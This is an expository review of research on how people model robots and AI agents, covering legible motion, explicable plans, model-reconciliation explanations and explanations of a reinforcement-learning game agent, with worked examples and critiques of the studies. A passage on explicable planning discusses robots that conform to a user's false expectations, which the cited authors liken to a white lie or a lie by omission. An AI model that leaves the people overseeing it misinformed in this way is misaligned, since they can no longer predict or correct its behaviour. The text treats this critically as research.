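Anthropomorphism, or attributing human characteristics to things that aren't human, often makes behaviour easier to describe and predict. Heider and Simmel used words such as "fights" and "chases" in their own account of the film because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to follow. Dennett defended the intentional stance towards chess computers for a similar reason. Designers can also use this habit by having a robot move in a way that makes its goal easy to infer.

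Other researchers emphasise the errors. Macrine (2026) argues that, for most of human evolution, only living bodies could converse fluently and respond to what others did. Language models now do both, so even people who know better automatically take them for agents with an inner life. Macrine predicts that such reactions will depend on how a system behaves, not on what its users believe about it. On this view, changing the interface should reduce these errors more than educating users.

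Macrine offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment. The descriptions by Heider and Simmel's students partly fit it, since the students presumably knew that triangles don't quarrel. But a student who writes that one triangle chased another may be choosing the shortest description, as Heider and Simmel did. The Corion experiments seem to count against the hypothesis, because a few written sentences greatly changed people's ratings. They may not contradict Macrine, though, since the participants read about Corion but never used it.

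Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate attributing goals from attributing human feelings and senses. When the employee thinks that the robot "wants" to deliver a parcel and will take the lowest-cost route, she is summarising its goal and costs in M_A, and she will predict its behaviour well as long as she knows what it can do. If she expects it to avoid a corridor because someone shouted at it there yesterday, she is attributing a grudge to it that isn't in M_A.

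Even the assumption that there is a goal can be wrong, since a robot may drift left only because a wheel is sticking. An observer who considers only trucks A and B will be 88% sure of A after one step, because Bayes' rule divides her belief only among the possibilities she has listed. If she adds random drifting to the list and thinks all three equally likely at first, the same step makes her only 59% sure of A. The maze experiments could not show how readily people add that possibility, because the researchers told participants at the start that the circles were intelligent.

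## Robot motion and plans made to match what people expect

Observers in the food-truck experiments had to infer the goal of a student who was only looking for lunch. A robot can make its goal easier to infer. If its designers can calculate what an observer will infer from each possible movement, they can program the robot to choose one that leads to the right conclusion.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties of a robot arm's motion as it reaches for one of two objects that stand close together. The motion is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

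### Reaching for one of two objects

In symbols, the two properties reverse the same conditional probability:

predictable path = the path with the highest P(path | goal)

legible path = the path with the highest P(goal | path so far)

Observers expect efficient movement, so the most predictable path is the most efficient one. For an arm with nothing in its way, that is the direct path. The legible path depends on Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning. It must be a likely way to reach the real goal and an unlikely way to reach the other one, so it bends away from the other object. Because early clues are more useful than late ones, the planner sums P(goal | path so far) over the whole movement, giving the first moments the most weight.

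Suppose two objects stand 60 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and the hand is reaching for the one on the right. If it moves directly, then after 20 cm of forward travel it is only about 3 cm to the right of centre, 40.6 cm from the right object and 42.2 cm from the left. With β at 0.5 per centimetre, an observer who initially thought the two objects equally likely should now be 69% sure that the hand is reaching for the right one. If the hand had swung 12 cm to the right by then, the distances would be 40.0 and 45.7 cm, and the observer should be 94% sure.

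The swing lengthens the path from 61 cm to 63 cm. An observer who already knew the goal would find this path less natural than the direct one, since it is only about a quarter as likely. The swing therefore makes the movement more legible but less predictable.

In the experiments by Dragan and colleagues, people watched a robot move and inferred its goal without taking part in the task. The results supported the formulas for predictability and legibility, including the prediction that the two properties can conflict.

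Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, measured how much a bend in the path improves people's guesses. Twenty people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two neighbouring objects on a screen, while a program guessed which object they wanted and helped them steer. People already knew their own goal, so the motion had to show them which object the program had guessed. Halfway through each trial, the dot stopped and the person said which object they thought that was. When the program helped along the direct path, people were right in 54% of trials, which is about chance. They were right in 96% with a moderate bend and 99% with a stronger one.

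Fifteen people then did a similar task with a real robot arm and two small boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9), but people pushed the controls 27% less, presumably because they could tell sooner that the robot had understood them. But some people in the screen experiment found the strongest bend too assertive and preferred the moderate one. Liu and colleagues did not examine what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. A bend towards the wrong object should make the mistake easier to notice, but a robot that steers more firmly when it is confident would be harder to correct.

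### What the person needs to know

Someone who meets a robot in a corridor can usually see where it is going but still needs to know on which side it will pass. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot.

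One version of the robot signalled its destination in a hallway. This added nothing, because an efficient path to one end of a hallway is never an efficient path to the other, so the most predictable path is already the most legible. People complained that this robot "ignored my location" and rated its competence 4.6 out of 9, compared with 5.1 for a version with no signalling. Two other versions signalled which side they would pass on and adapted to the side the person seemed to prefer. They scored 5.7 and 5.8 for competence, and people walked more smoothly around them.

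Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly across the five versions. These ratings may not have captured the benefit, because the robot's destination was never in doubt. In a second study, also with 45 people, Goyal and colleagues found that legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although the participants' ratings did not consistently show this.

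### From movements to whole plans

For movement, the designer can guess roughly what M_H, the person's model of the robot, contains, because nearly everyone expects the shorter path. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explicability?* that this is much harder for a plan made of tasks, because people may have very different ideas about what the robot can do and the cost of each action.

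Explicability measures how close a plan comes to what the observer expects. One common definition uses the difference in cost, with both costs taken from the human's model:

gap = cost of the chosen plan in M_H − cost of the expected plan in M_H

The smaller the gap, the more explicable the plan. The delivery robot's costs include a penalty of 30 for passing the busy kitchen, so in its own model, M_A, the short corridor costs 50 and the long one 35. The employee doesn't know about the penalty, so in the employee's model, M_H, the short corridor costs 20 and the long one 35. The gap is therefore 15 if the robot takes the long corridor and zero if it takes the short one.

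Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, proposed that a robot should minimise its own cost plus α times the distance between its plan and the expected one, where α sets how much expectations matter. If the distance is the difference in cost between the two routes, the long corridor scores 35 + 15α and the short one 50. The robot will take the short corridor, as the employee expects, only if α is above 1.

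To use this rule, the robot needs an estimate of what people expect, because it cannot observe M_H directly. Zhang and colleagues assumed that people understand a plan by assigning each action to a task, such as "collect" or "store". If a rover drives to a square and straight back again, an observer may be unable to tell what the second move was for, and so leave it unlabelled. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label. Zhang and colleagues trained a statistical model on labelled plans to predict which actions people would leave unlabelled, and the planner then searched for plans with few such actions.

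In the test with a physical robot, the robot built towers from blocks on a table. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. In one problem, a heavy block stood on the left. The plan that took the least effort was to leave it there and stack the light blocks on top, although this took more moves. The explicable plan was to move the heavy block.

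Thirteen people watched videos of explicable plans and least-effort plans for eight problems and labelled the actions. They could assign 97.3% of the actions to the task in the explicable plans, compared with 77.8% in the least-effort plans. Their average ratings for comprehensibility were 9.65 and 6.92 out of 10, respectively. How much extra effort a robot needs to follow an explicable plan depends on the task. In a simulated rover world, plans that took the observer into account averaged 24.6 steps, compared with 23.1 for ordinary plans.

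These differences are large, but the researchers chose test problems in which the optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the differences would be smaller on typical problems. It is also uncertain whether the labels measure expectations. *Explicability?*, which four members of Zhang's team co-wrote, criticises the method on this point. A person may be able to say what an action is for without having expected it. Chakraborti and colleagues add that people's labels may reflect what they want the robot to do. Two people could give the same label to a robot's plan to vacuum at night, one because they don't expect it and the other because they don't want it.

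### When the robot may have an unknown model

The three measures rest on different assumptions about the observer. In the usual definition of legibility, she considers several possible goals, one of which is right. For explicability and predictability she has a single model, which may be wrong for explicability but is right for predictability. A designer who wants a robot to be both legible and explicable would have to assume two different observers.

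Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, combined the measures by giving the observer one more hypothesis, which they call M⁰. It stands for the possibility that the robot has some model she hasn't thought of, or has broken down. She gives M⁰ a low probability at first. Since she has no idea what such a robot would do, M⁰ makes every course of action equally likely, as if the robot were acting at random. As she watches, she updates her belief in each hypothesis by Bayes' rule. The measures then become, up to a scaling factor:

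explicability = 1 − P(M⁰ | actions so far)

legibility = P(the robot's real goal | actions so far)

predictability = P(what the robot will in fact do next | actions so far)

Legibility can also concern another part of the robot's model, such as what the robot can do. An action is explicable if at least one of the models the observer already had in mind accounts for it, even if that model is wrong.

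A plan can have one of these properties without the others. Once the delivery robot is in the long corridor, it can only come out at the far end, so the employee can predict the rest of its route without knowing why it is there. If two corridors were equally short, taking either would be explicable, but she couldn't predict which the robot would choose.

The extra hypothesis also explains why a very odd movement can stop being legible. Suppose the robot's hand swings 40 cm to the right instead of 12, making the path 95 cm long. An observer who considers only the two objects should be 99.9% sure that the hand is going to the one on the right, because the detour would be even more wasteful on the way to the one on the left. For this observer, a wider swing would always make the goal clearer.

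Suppose she initially gives M⁰ a 1% chance, and the wide swing has a probability of one in a thousand under M⁰. If she expects a robot that wants the right-hand object to take the direct path 30% of the time, she should expect the wide swing from it about once in 77 million movements. The swing is therefore far less likely if the robot wants the right-hand object than under M⁰, and her belief that it wants that object falls below 1%. With the 12 cm swing, M⁰ makes almost no difference, and she remains 94% sure that the robot wants the right-hand object.

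In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) let the planner exaggerate a robot's movement only within a "trust region", so that it would not become too surprising. In tests with people new to the robot, legibility increased inside this region. Outside it, people found the motion confusing and were significantly less confident that they knew the goal.

### What people answered

Sreedharan and colleagues tested their account in three online studies, using maps of an office where a robot might be fetching coffee or mail. In the third study, which concerned odd movements, each participant saw the beginning of a route on one of two maps and said which one the robot was fetching. One route led fairly directly to the coffee. The other wandered far to the side, to a point from which the robot could no longer reach the mail because it could not move backwards. Under the usual definition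 of legibility, people should have been able to infer from this second route that the robot was fetching coffee, since the mail was ruled out.

Of the 30 people with usable answers for the odd route, 27 said that the robot wanted neither coffee nor mail. Of the 31 who saw the direct route, 28 said that it wanted coffee.

The contrast is striking, but the researchers had made other goals easy to think of. They told participants that the robot might have other tasks, and they drew a plant and a bin on each map so that each possible route led toward an unrelated object. Some of the 27 may have thought the robot was going to the bin, an ordinary goal that doesn't require the unknown model M⁰. Nobody saw the odd route without the hint and the extra objects, so the study cannot show how readily people think of an unknown model on their own.

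The other two studies measured surprise. In the first, 22 people compared two maps on which the robot took the same detour, but one map had more good alternative routes. They found the detour slightly more surprising on that map (8.2 against 7.6 out of 10), as the account predicts, because better alternatives make the detour less probable. In the second, one group saw a route that fitted both coffee and mail, and the other saw a route that fitted only coffee. The account predicts equal surprise, and the averages of 2.2 and 1.9 out of 7 did not differ significantly. However, with about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

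### Legible plans from ordinary planners

Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* describes a method that does not require a new planner, so robots that use standard planning software could adopt these ideas more easily.

The method uses an existing program that can find many different plans for the same goal, up to 200 in tests. It translates each plan into the observer's model. At each step, it compares the least effort needed to reach a possible goal with the least effort needed by a plan that includes everything the observer has seen so far. If these are 20 and 25, the robot's actions fit that goal with a score of 20/25, or 0.8. The scores for all the possible goals give the observer's likely beliefs about the goal. The method then ranks the plans by how clearly they point to the real goal, minus a penalty for length, and chooses the top one.

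Persiani and Hellström give the example of a scout robot that searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows it on a map that shows the rooms but not the obstacles. The robot evaluates legibility using the commander's map and cost using its own map. It may cross difficult ground to stay away from rooms she might wrongly think it is heading for.

The researchers tested the method on nine standard planning problems, such as delivering goods and stacking blocks. With no penalty for length, legible plans could become three to six times as long as the shortest ones, because in some problems the robot could keep making its goal look more likely by moving in loops. With a strong penalty, plans were hardly longer or more legible. Between these extremes, the gain in legibility for a given increase in length varied greatly. In a grid world with no penalty, plans that were 35% longer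 improved the legibility score by only 3%.

The observers were all simulations that missed a random share of the robot's actions, and Persiani and Hellström leave tests with people to future work. It would be good to start those tests with the loops. The simulated observers considered only a fixed list of goals, so a loop could count as evidence for one of them, whereas a person who saw a robot circling might well decide that it had broken down.

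### The price of doing what people expect

A robot that conforms to a wrong expectation does extra work to look sensible and leaves the expectation uncorrected. If the delivery robot goes past the kitchen because the employee expects it to, each trip's plan cost is 15 higher than necessary. After a hundred trips the excess is 1,500, and she still doesn't know that the kitchen matters. She has had no automation surprises and so no reason to revise her model, like the pilots whose normal takeoffs never taught them about the autothrottle. If the kitchen is one day too crowded to pass, the detour will surprise her as much as it would have on the first day.

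Likewise, someone who saw only the explicable plans for the towers of blocks would have no reason to suspect that some blocks were heavier than others. A high comprehensibility rating can therefore mean that the robot has not corrected a person's mistake.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, accept much of this objection. They note that such behaviour reinforces false ideas about the robot and could count as deception, although they compare it to a white lie because it is only meant to make the interaction easier. They also suggest a milder version, in which the robot chooses, from the plans that are optimal in its own model, the one closest to what the observer expects. This avoids the wasted effort but leaves the observer mistaken, which they call a lie by omission. It also would not change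 what the delivery robot does, because that robot has only one optimal plan.

The objection matters more the longer people deal with the robot. A visitor who passes it once in a lobby gains little from learning about its costs, and a robot that behaves as she expects spares her a moment of confusion. An employee who sees it every day would get used to the detour anyway. Chakraborti and colleagues think the need for explicable behaviour will probably shrink as people get used to an agent's quirks, but they had no long-term studies to confirm this because existing research covered only single encounters.

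They do not expect the need for legible motion to shrink in the same way. Even someone who knows everything about a robot arm's model except its current goal cannot tell from a direct path which of two neighbouring objects it is reaching for.

A robot also sometimes cannot do what people expect. The robot whose arm sticks out cannot take the short corridor, however much weight it gives to the employee's expectations. It can make its detour explicable only by changing what she expects, by telling her about the arm.

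## The search robot with a changed map: explaining a plan by correcting the listener's model

A search robot enters a damaged building while its commander stays outside with the old map. Rubble now blocks some corridors, and collapsed walls have opened new ways through. The robot plans with a map that includes these changes, so its routes can look foolish to the commander, and it may be unable to take the route she expects. It could send her every change, but she is busy running the operation and the radio link may be slow. It needs to send only the few changes that would explain its route to her.

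*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a problem that a computer can solve. Most earlier programs explained a plan using only the planner's own model, as though the listener shared it. A model reconciliation problem consists of the agent's model M_A, the human's model M_H, and a plan that is optimal in M_A. An explanation is a set of corrections to M_H. Each correction adds something that is in M_A or removes something that isn't, so the robot cannot justify its plan with a fact it has made up. A correction can concern the starting state, the goal, or an action's preconditions, effects or cost.

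An explanation E is complete if

cost of the plan in M_H + E = cost of the cheapest plan in M_H + E

In other words, once the commander has made the corrections, no other plan looks better to her than the robot's.

### Which facts to tell

Suppose three routes lead to the room the robot has to photograph. The commander believes they cost 5, 7 and 8. Rubble has raised the cost of the first to 12 and the second to 9, while the third still costs 8. A wall has also collapsed in another wing, off all three routes. The robot takes the third route, but the commander expected the first.

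| What the robot tells her | Costs in her model | Route she then expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 7, 8 | First |
| Rubble on the first route | 12, 7, 8 | Second |
| Rubble on the second route | 5, 9, 8 | First |
| Collapsed wall | 5, 7, 8 | First |
| Rubble on both routes | 12, 9, 8 | Third |

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish several kinds of explanation. A full explanation gives every difference between the two models, here three facts. It always works, but it can be very long. A plan-only explanation gives just the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. Here there are none, because the third route costs 8 in both models, so the robot would tell the commander nothing and she would go on expecting the first route. She needs to know what is wrong with the routes the robot didn't take.

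A minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that makes the robot's plan optimal in her model. In the example, it consists of the two facts about rubble. But if she later learns another true fact, the plan may no longer be optimal in her model. A minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that keeps the plan optimal whatever other differences she discovers between her model and the robot's. Here the same two facts are enough, because the collapsed wall affects none of the routes.

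The two kinds of explanation differ in an example with a real robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Its "tuck" action does both. Someone who knows none of this expects it to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, so she wonders why it tucks in its arm before driving. The minimally complete explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. If she then learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan she had accepted will seem to lack a separate crouching step, because she doesn't know that the tuck action lowers the torso too.

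The minimally monotonic explanation is that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. Tucking then prepares the robot to drive as well as crouching does, and the plan still makes sense if she later learns that the arm must be tucked. This explanation leaves out the only fact in the shorter one, so a robot can't always start with the shorter explanation and add to it when necessary.

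### Searching through possible models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from M_H and tries the corrections one at a time, then in pairs, and so on. After each change, it runs a planner to check whether the robot's plan is now optimal. The first model that passes gives the shortest explanation. The program saves time by first trying corrections that affect the robot's plan or the plan the person would currently expect. In the example, it would try the rubble on the first route before the collapsed wall.

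With k differences there are 2^k possible models, so three differences give 8 and ten give 1,024. The program may have to solve a planning problem for each one. In one block-stacking task, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the other direction, starting from M_A and looking for the largest set of facts that the robot can safely leave out. If leaving out a set of facts makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences, the program examined between 32 and 128 of the 1,024 models.

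How much the robot can leave out depends on the task. In a simulated rover world with ten differences between the robot's model and the human's, one or two facts were enough for a minimally complete explanation. In a delivery world with five differences, the robot had to give four or all five. Chakraborti and colleagues created the human models by deleting random parts of the robot's model, so the figures may not hold for the mistakes people actually make.

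### Explaining, conforming or doing some of each

The robot can also avoid having to explain by choosing an explicable plan, one close to what the commander expects. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a program that chooses the plan and the explanation together. Suppose communicating each fact counts as *a* units of travel.

| Facts the robot gives | Route it takes | Total cost | Cheapest when |
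|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble on both routes | Third | 8 + 2a | a is below 1 |
| Rubble on the first route | Second | 9 + a | a is between 1 and 3 |
| None | First | 12 | a is above 3 |

At a = 1 the first two options both cost 10, and at a = 3 the last two both cost 12. A full explanation would cost 8 + 3a, so it is never the best choice. In the middle option, the commander correctly predicts the second route but thinks it will cost 7 when it costs 9, so the robot will take longer than she expects.

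The program minimises

number of facts + α × extra cost of the plan

where the extra cost is measured against the robot's cheapest plan. This amounts to the same comparison with α = 1/a, so the choice changes at α = 1 and α = 1/3. A rover on Mars with a poor radio link would have a low α and would more often do what people expect.

In a demonstration, a Fetch robot operated in a building with simulated damage, where rubble blocked the route the commander expected it to take. With a low α, the robot cleared other rubble and had to explain one fact. With a higher α, it used a newly opened passage and had to explain three. Even the plan closest to the commander's expectations needed some explanation, because the expected route was impossible.

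In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) went further by making each explanation to the commander an action in the plan, with its own cost. She can then also learn facts by watching the robot's ordinary actions. In their example, most moves cost 10. When communicating a fact costs 1, the robot explains two facts and takes its lowest-cost route. When it costs 100, the robot goes through a door that the commander thinks is locked. This shows her that the door is unlocked, so the robot has to explain only one other fact, that a corridor is blocked.

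This method also lets the robot use an ordinary planner instead of searching through whole models. It solved all 15 test problems about lifts, while the older search solved one. The older search did slightly better in one of the other four domains.

The value of a is hard to set. Chakraborti and colleagues counted only the robot's costs but acknowledge that the commander's effort to understand a fact should count as well. Leaving her misinformed should arguably count too, since the robot's next job may be in the wing with the collapsed wall.

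### Two studies with people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical follow-up to the earlier paper with the same main title, tested whether people give and understand explanations of this kind. In the first study, 22 participants played the robot. For each of 12 routes, they saw the true map with the route on it, next to a teammate's outdated map, and marked corrections on the teammate's map to show that the route was valid and the best available.

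The researchers asked 12 participants only to make sure the explanation worked. These people mostly gave full explanations, perhaps because there were few differences between the maps and no time limit. The other 10 also had to use as little information as they thought necessary, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

This shows that people can find the short explanation, but not that they would naturally look for it, because the instructions nearly spelled out the definition of a complete explanation and the second group also had to be brief. More revealingly, many participants added explanations of their own in words, and they were less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary. Some compared the route with a particular alternative or worked out the costs. Others left out facts that a teammate could infer from watching, such as that a corridor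 must be clear if the robot has just driven through it.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. On each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and judged whether it was the best one or merely one that worked. Before judging, they could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map. People who asked usually gave the right answer. They also did well on the few maps where a plan-only explanation showed that the route worked but not that it was the best. Calling the route the best would have been wrong on those maps, so they can't have been giving that answer every time they got an explanation.

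Participants asked for explanations less often when the robot's route was the best one on their own map. They still asked roughly a third of the time, although in theory they needed no explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest this was because people are not perfect planners and the game rewarded caution.

The scoring supports the second reason. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and requesting an explanation deducted 5. Since a wrong answer left people 70 points worse off than a correct one, an explanation that would settle the matter was worth requesting for anyone who saw more than about a 7% chance of being wrong. The researchers also threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting a route that didn't work, although there were no such routes. A busy commander who has to interrupt her work might ask for explanations much less often.

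Both samples were small. The first study compared groups of only 12 and 10, so a few people with unusual habits could have changed the result. The researchers recruited its participants by having their department's secretary email students, and the second study's participants were aged 19 to 31. Students from a computing school are probably more used to shortest-path puzzles than most people, and neither study shows how an experienced rescue commander would respond under pressure.

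In the second study, the "third" is roughly 13 requests in 40 cases. Participants seemed to fall into two groups, those who asked often and those who seldom did, so the figure depends on how many of each took part. The reported counts are also puzzling, because 27 people with 12 maps each would make 324 judgements, but the paper lists 447 cases.

The studies also did not test whether participants could predict the robot's next route, which matters for anyone who works with a robot every day. Participants could tell that a route was good once they had the relevant facts, but a minimally complete explanation deliberately leaves the other errors in M_H uncorrected, so it may do little to help them predict the next one.

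### When the robot doesn't have the commander's map

In both studies, the researchers knew exactly what was on the listener's map because they had drawn it. A real commander may have heard about some of the rubble from a firefighter, and the robot may not know this. Without knowing her model, M_H, the robot can't calculate which facts she lacks.

One solution is to give an explanation that works for every model she might have, which Sreedharan and colleagues call a conformant explanation in their book. If the robot can't tell whether she knows about the rubble on the first route, it mentions the rubble on both routes, at the risk of telling her something she already knows. The more uncertain the robot is, the longer such an explanation can become. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) covers robots that can assign a probability to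 each possible model. A robot that was 95% sure she knew about the first route might reasonably mention only the second.

The method in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) works without a written-out version of M_H. It trains a simple model to predict how each possible explanation would change people's expectations, then uses these predictions to choose a short explanation. The robot still needs data from people whose expectations resemble the commander's.

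In *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022), the robot finds out what the human believes by talking with her. In one example, block A is on top of block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The robot's plan has four steps: lift A off B, put it down, pick up B and put it on A. The human thinks the single step of putting B on A is enough. From her answer, the robot works out that she doesn't know it must be holding a block to stack it, and tells her. She then suggests two steps, picking up B and putting it on A. The robot replies that it can't pick up a block with another on top, and she accepts the four-step plan.

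She has a third misconception, about when the robot can lift one block off another, but it doesn't affect this plan, so neither she nor the robot notices it before the conversation ends. In a later task with three blocks, she suggests a plan that depends on the misconception, and the robot can then correct it.

This works because a wrong prediction gives information about the model that produced it, as in inverse planning. But Ho and Tran assume that both sides are truthful, use the same terms and understand each other perfectly. The "human" in their system is also a program. When it disagrees, it replies with a better plan, the exact reasons the robot's plan would fail in its own model, or a list of the corrections it didn't need. A human commander is more likely to ask why the robot isn't using the main corridor, a question that might fit several misconceptions.

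### When the listener can't work out the best plan

Model reconciliation also assumes that a person with the right facts will find the right plan. The employee could not do this with fifty parcels and six lifts to think about. A long explanation given all at once also requires her to remember each fact until it becomes relevant.

Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, tried spreading the explanation over the course of the plan. Their program compares the robot's plan with the plan the person expects and gives the next facts just before the first step where the two differ. In one version, the new facts must also keep the earlier steps sensible to the person. In another, only the next step has to make sense, on the assumption that a busy person won't think back over earlier steps. A third version accepts any of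 several equally good plans the person might expect.

The researchers recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated Mars rover. The instructions left out some of the rover's limits, such as its small storage space and the need to calibrate its camera. Participants watched 30 actions, two of which the researchers had inserted at random, and marked the ones that seemed questionable. They also had to solve spatial puzzles, which kept them busy.

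| When participants received the facts | Correct judgements | Actions they questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally complete explanation, all together | 80% | 7.3 |
| The same explanation, split up at random | 75% | 8.8 |
| Just before they were needed (three versions) | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |

The random split shows that smaller portions don't help by themselves. Having less to learn doesn't fully explain the benefit of the timed versions either, because one of the three contained six facts, one more than the minimally complete explanation, and people still did better with it. They also reported a lower workload with the timed versions.

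However, the researchers used only 94 of the 150 responses, discarding those from participants who had failed to identify the two random actions. The results therefore describe the people who paid the most attention or understood the task best, and timing might matter more or less for everyone else.

Better timing doesn't help someone who has all the facts but can't see what follows from them. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in *Expectation-Aware Planning* that such a person also needs help with the reasoning, and they suggest simplifying the model, showing why a particular alternative fails, or explaining what each action makes possible. Participants in the map study did something similar when they compared routes and added up costs.

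The reasoning is even harder to follow when the robot has to explain why there is no plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) studies this problem in systems that combine discrete choices with continuously changing quantities. In its main example, a warehouse robot chooses which cell of a grid to enter next while its battery runs down. The human believes the robot can deliver a box, but in the robot's model every route fails.

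Sarwar's program goes through the human's routes one by one. It first checks the grid alone, which is quick. If a route crosses a cell that the human doesn't know is blocked, the program reports the obstacle and drops every other route that makes the same move. If the grid allows the route, the program checks the battery. One route crosses an oil spill, where the robot uses charge twice as fast, so it would run out before reaching the charger. The program then finds a small set of conditions that can't all hold and reports the stretch of the route they belong to.

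Explaining a single route took 0.2 seconds on average. But when routes could have up to 15 moves, one problem had 98,862 routes and took more than three and a half hours. The program found only three impossible moves but 41,513 stretches where the battery or another continuous condition ruled the route out. That list is too long for anyone to read. A person would want to hear that the oil spill drains the battery too quickly, and would have to work out for herself that this rules out thousands of routes. Sarwar tested the method only on computers, and it still requires the robot to have the human's model.

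### When the listener doesn't believe the explanation

In the original formulation, the commander adds each fact to her model as soon as she hears it. If she doubts the robot, two true facts may not be enough to convince her that the third route is best. Suppose she believes its reports of rubble are correct with probability p. She then expects the first route to cost 5 + 7p and the second to cost 7 + 2p, so the third route, at 8, looks best only if p is at least 0.5. She will find the robot easier to believe if it can show her the rubble on camera, just as driving through a door shows that the door is open.

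She might also be right to doubt it, because the robot's sensors can fail. Model reconciliation treats M_A as the truth, but *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows corrections in both directions. The robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments, and the user can ask in ordinary language why the robot won't do something.

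A language model picks out the object and action in the question, then searches the robot's own models for the mismatch. The robot may not recognise that type of object, may not have detected one nearby, may lack the skill, or may believe a precondition is unmet. It may also be able to do the task after all. The question shows what the user expects, so the robot doesn't need a complete M_H. If the robot explains that it can't see a green cup, the user can insist there is one, and the program will suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view or add the cup to the robot's model. If the robot wrongly believes the microwave is closed, the user can say that it's open.

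Besch and colleagues tested the method on 40 recorded or staged situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every case of an undetected object and 79% of the cases with a missing precondition. Its suggestions for finding an undetected object were right 78% of the time. Some errors came from the robot's internal names. For example, the robot stored a kitchen cabinet under an IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes interpreted as an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary raised the accuracy for missing preconditions from 79% to 92%.

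One of the researchers marked the answers, and so did the language model that had produced them. Their marks agreed closely, but neither was an independent judge. The experimenters operated the real robot themselves, so nobody yet knows whether the explanations help the robot's intended users.

The program also accepts the user's correction without checking who is right about the microwave, which is reasonable when the user is sitting in front of it. But the search robot's commander can't see the corridors. If she could overrule the robot's map in the same way, she might replace a correct report of rubble with a clear passage from her old map.

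## Game-playing agents: whether watching and explanations improve prediction

Model reconciliation works when a robot's planning model is a list of facts, because the robot can then pick out the few that its commander lacks. An agent that has learned to play a game has no such list. Training has adjusted millions of numbers inside it, and nobody wrote down the rules it follows. People can still watch it play, and researchers can show them some of the quantities it calculates before each move.

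*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people understand an agent and predict its next move. The agent was simple by today's standards, which made it possible to compare people's predictions with its behaviour one decision at a time.

### A tank with four targets

Anderson and colleagues built their own strategy game so that everyone would face the same few choices. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each decision point, it has to attack an object in one of the quadrants, and that object may belong to an enemy or a friend. It gains points when enemies lose health, and loses points when it or its friends lose health. After destroying a target, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. The round ends when the tank is destroyed.

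The agent had learned to play by reinforcement learning, which means that it tried out actions and adjusted its estimates of their value according to the points they brought. For each possible attack it had six estimates, one for each type of reward, such as points gained for damaging enemy forts or lost for damaging friendly ones. During training, it updated each estimate after every action:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (points received + γ × estimate for the next action)

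Here α was 0.1, so each experience moved the estimate a tenth of the way towards the new evidence. γ was 0.9, so later points counted for slightly less. Suppose the old estimate is 50, the attack brings 21 points, and the estimate for the next attack is 60. The new evidence is 21 + 0.9 × 60 = 75, so the estimate rises to 52.5. After 30,000 games of training, the agent added up the six estimates for each attack and chose the one with the highest total.

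A person can therefore know the agent's goal and all its possible actions and still predict its choices badly, because she doesn't know its estimate of how many points each attack will earn.

### What the agent looked at and what it expected

Reward bars, one of the two explanations, showed these estimates. For example, the bars for attacking a large fort might show +70 for damaging enemy forts, +50 for destroying them and −40 for harming friends later, for a total of 80. If the bars for another attack added up to 60, a viewer could see which type of reward made the difference. There were 24 bars in all, six for each of the four possible attacks.

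The other explanation, saliency maps, showed which objects affected the estimates most. To make a map, a program changed one property of an object, for example by altering its health by 30% or turning a friend into an enemy, and recalculated the estimate. The more the estimate changed, the brighter the object appeared. The map did not show whether an object made an attack more or less attractive.

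The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None were studying computer science or had taken a course in AI, though most had played strategy games. Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned them to see saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither.

All participants watched the same 14 decisions. For each one, they clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw the agent's choice and any explanation their group received, so an explanation could help only with later predictions.

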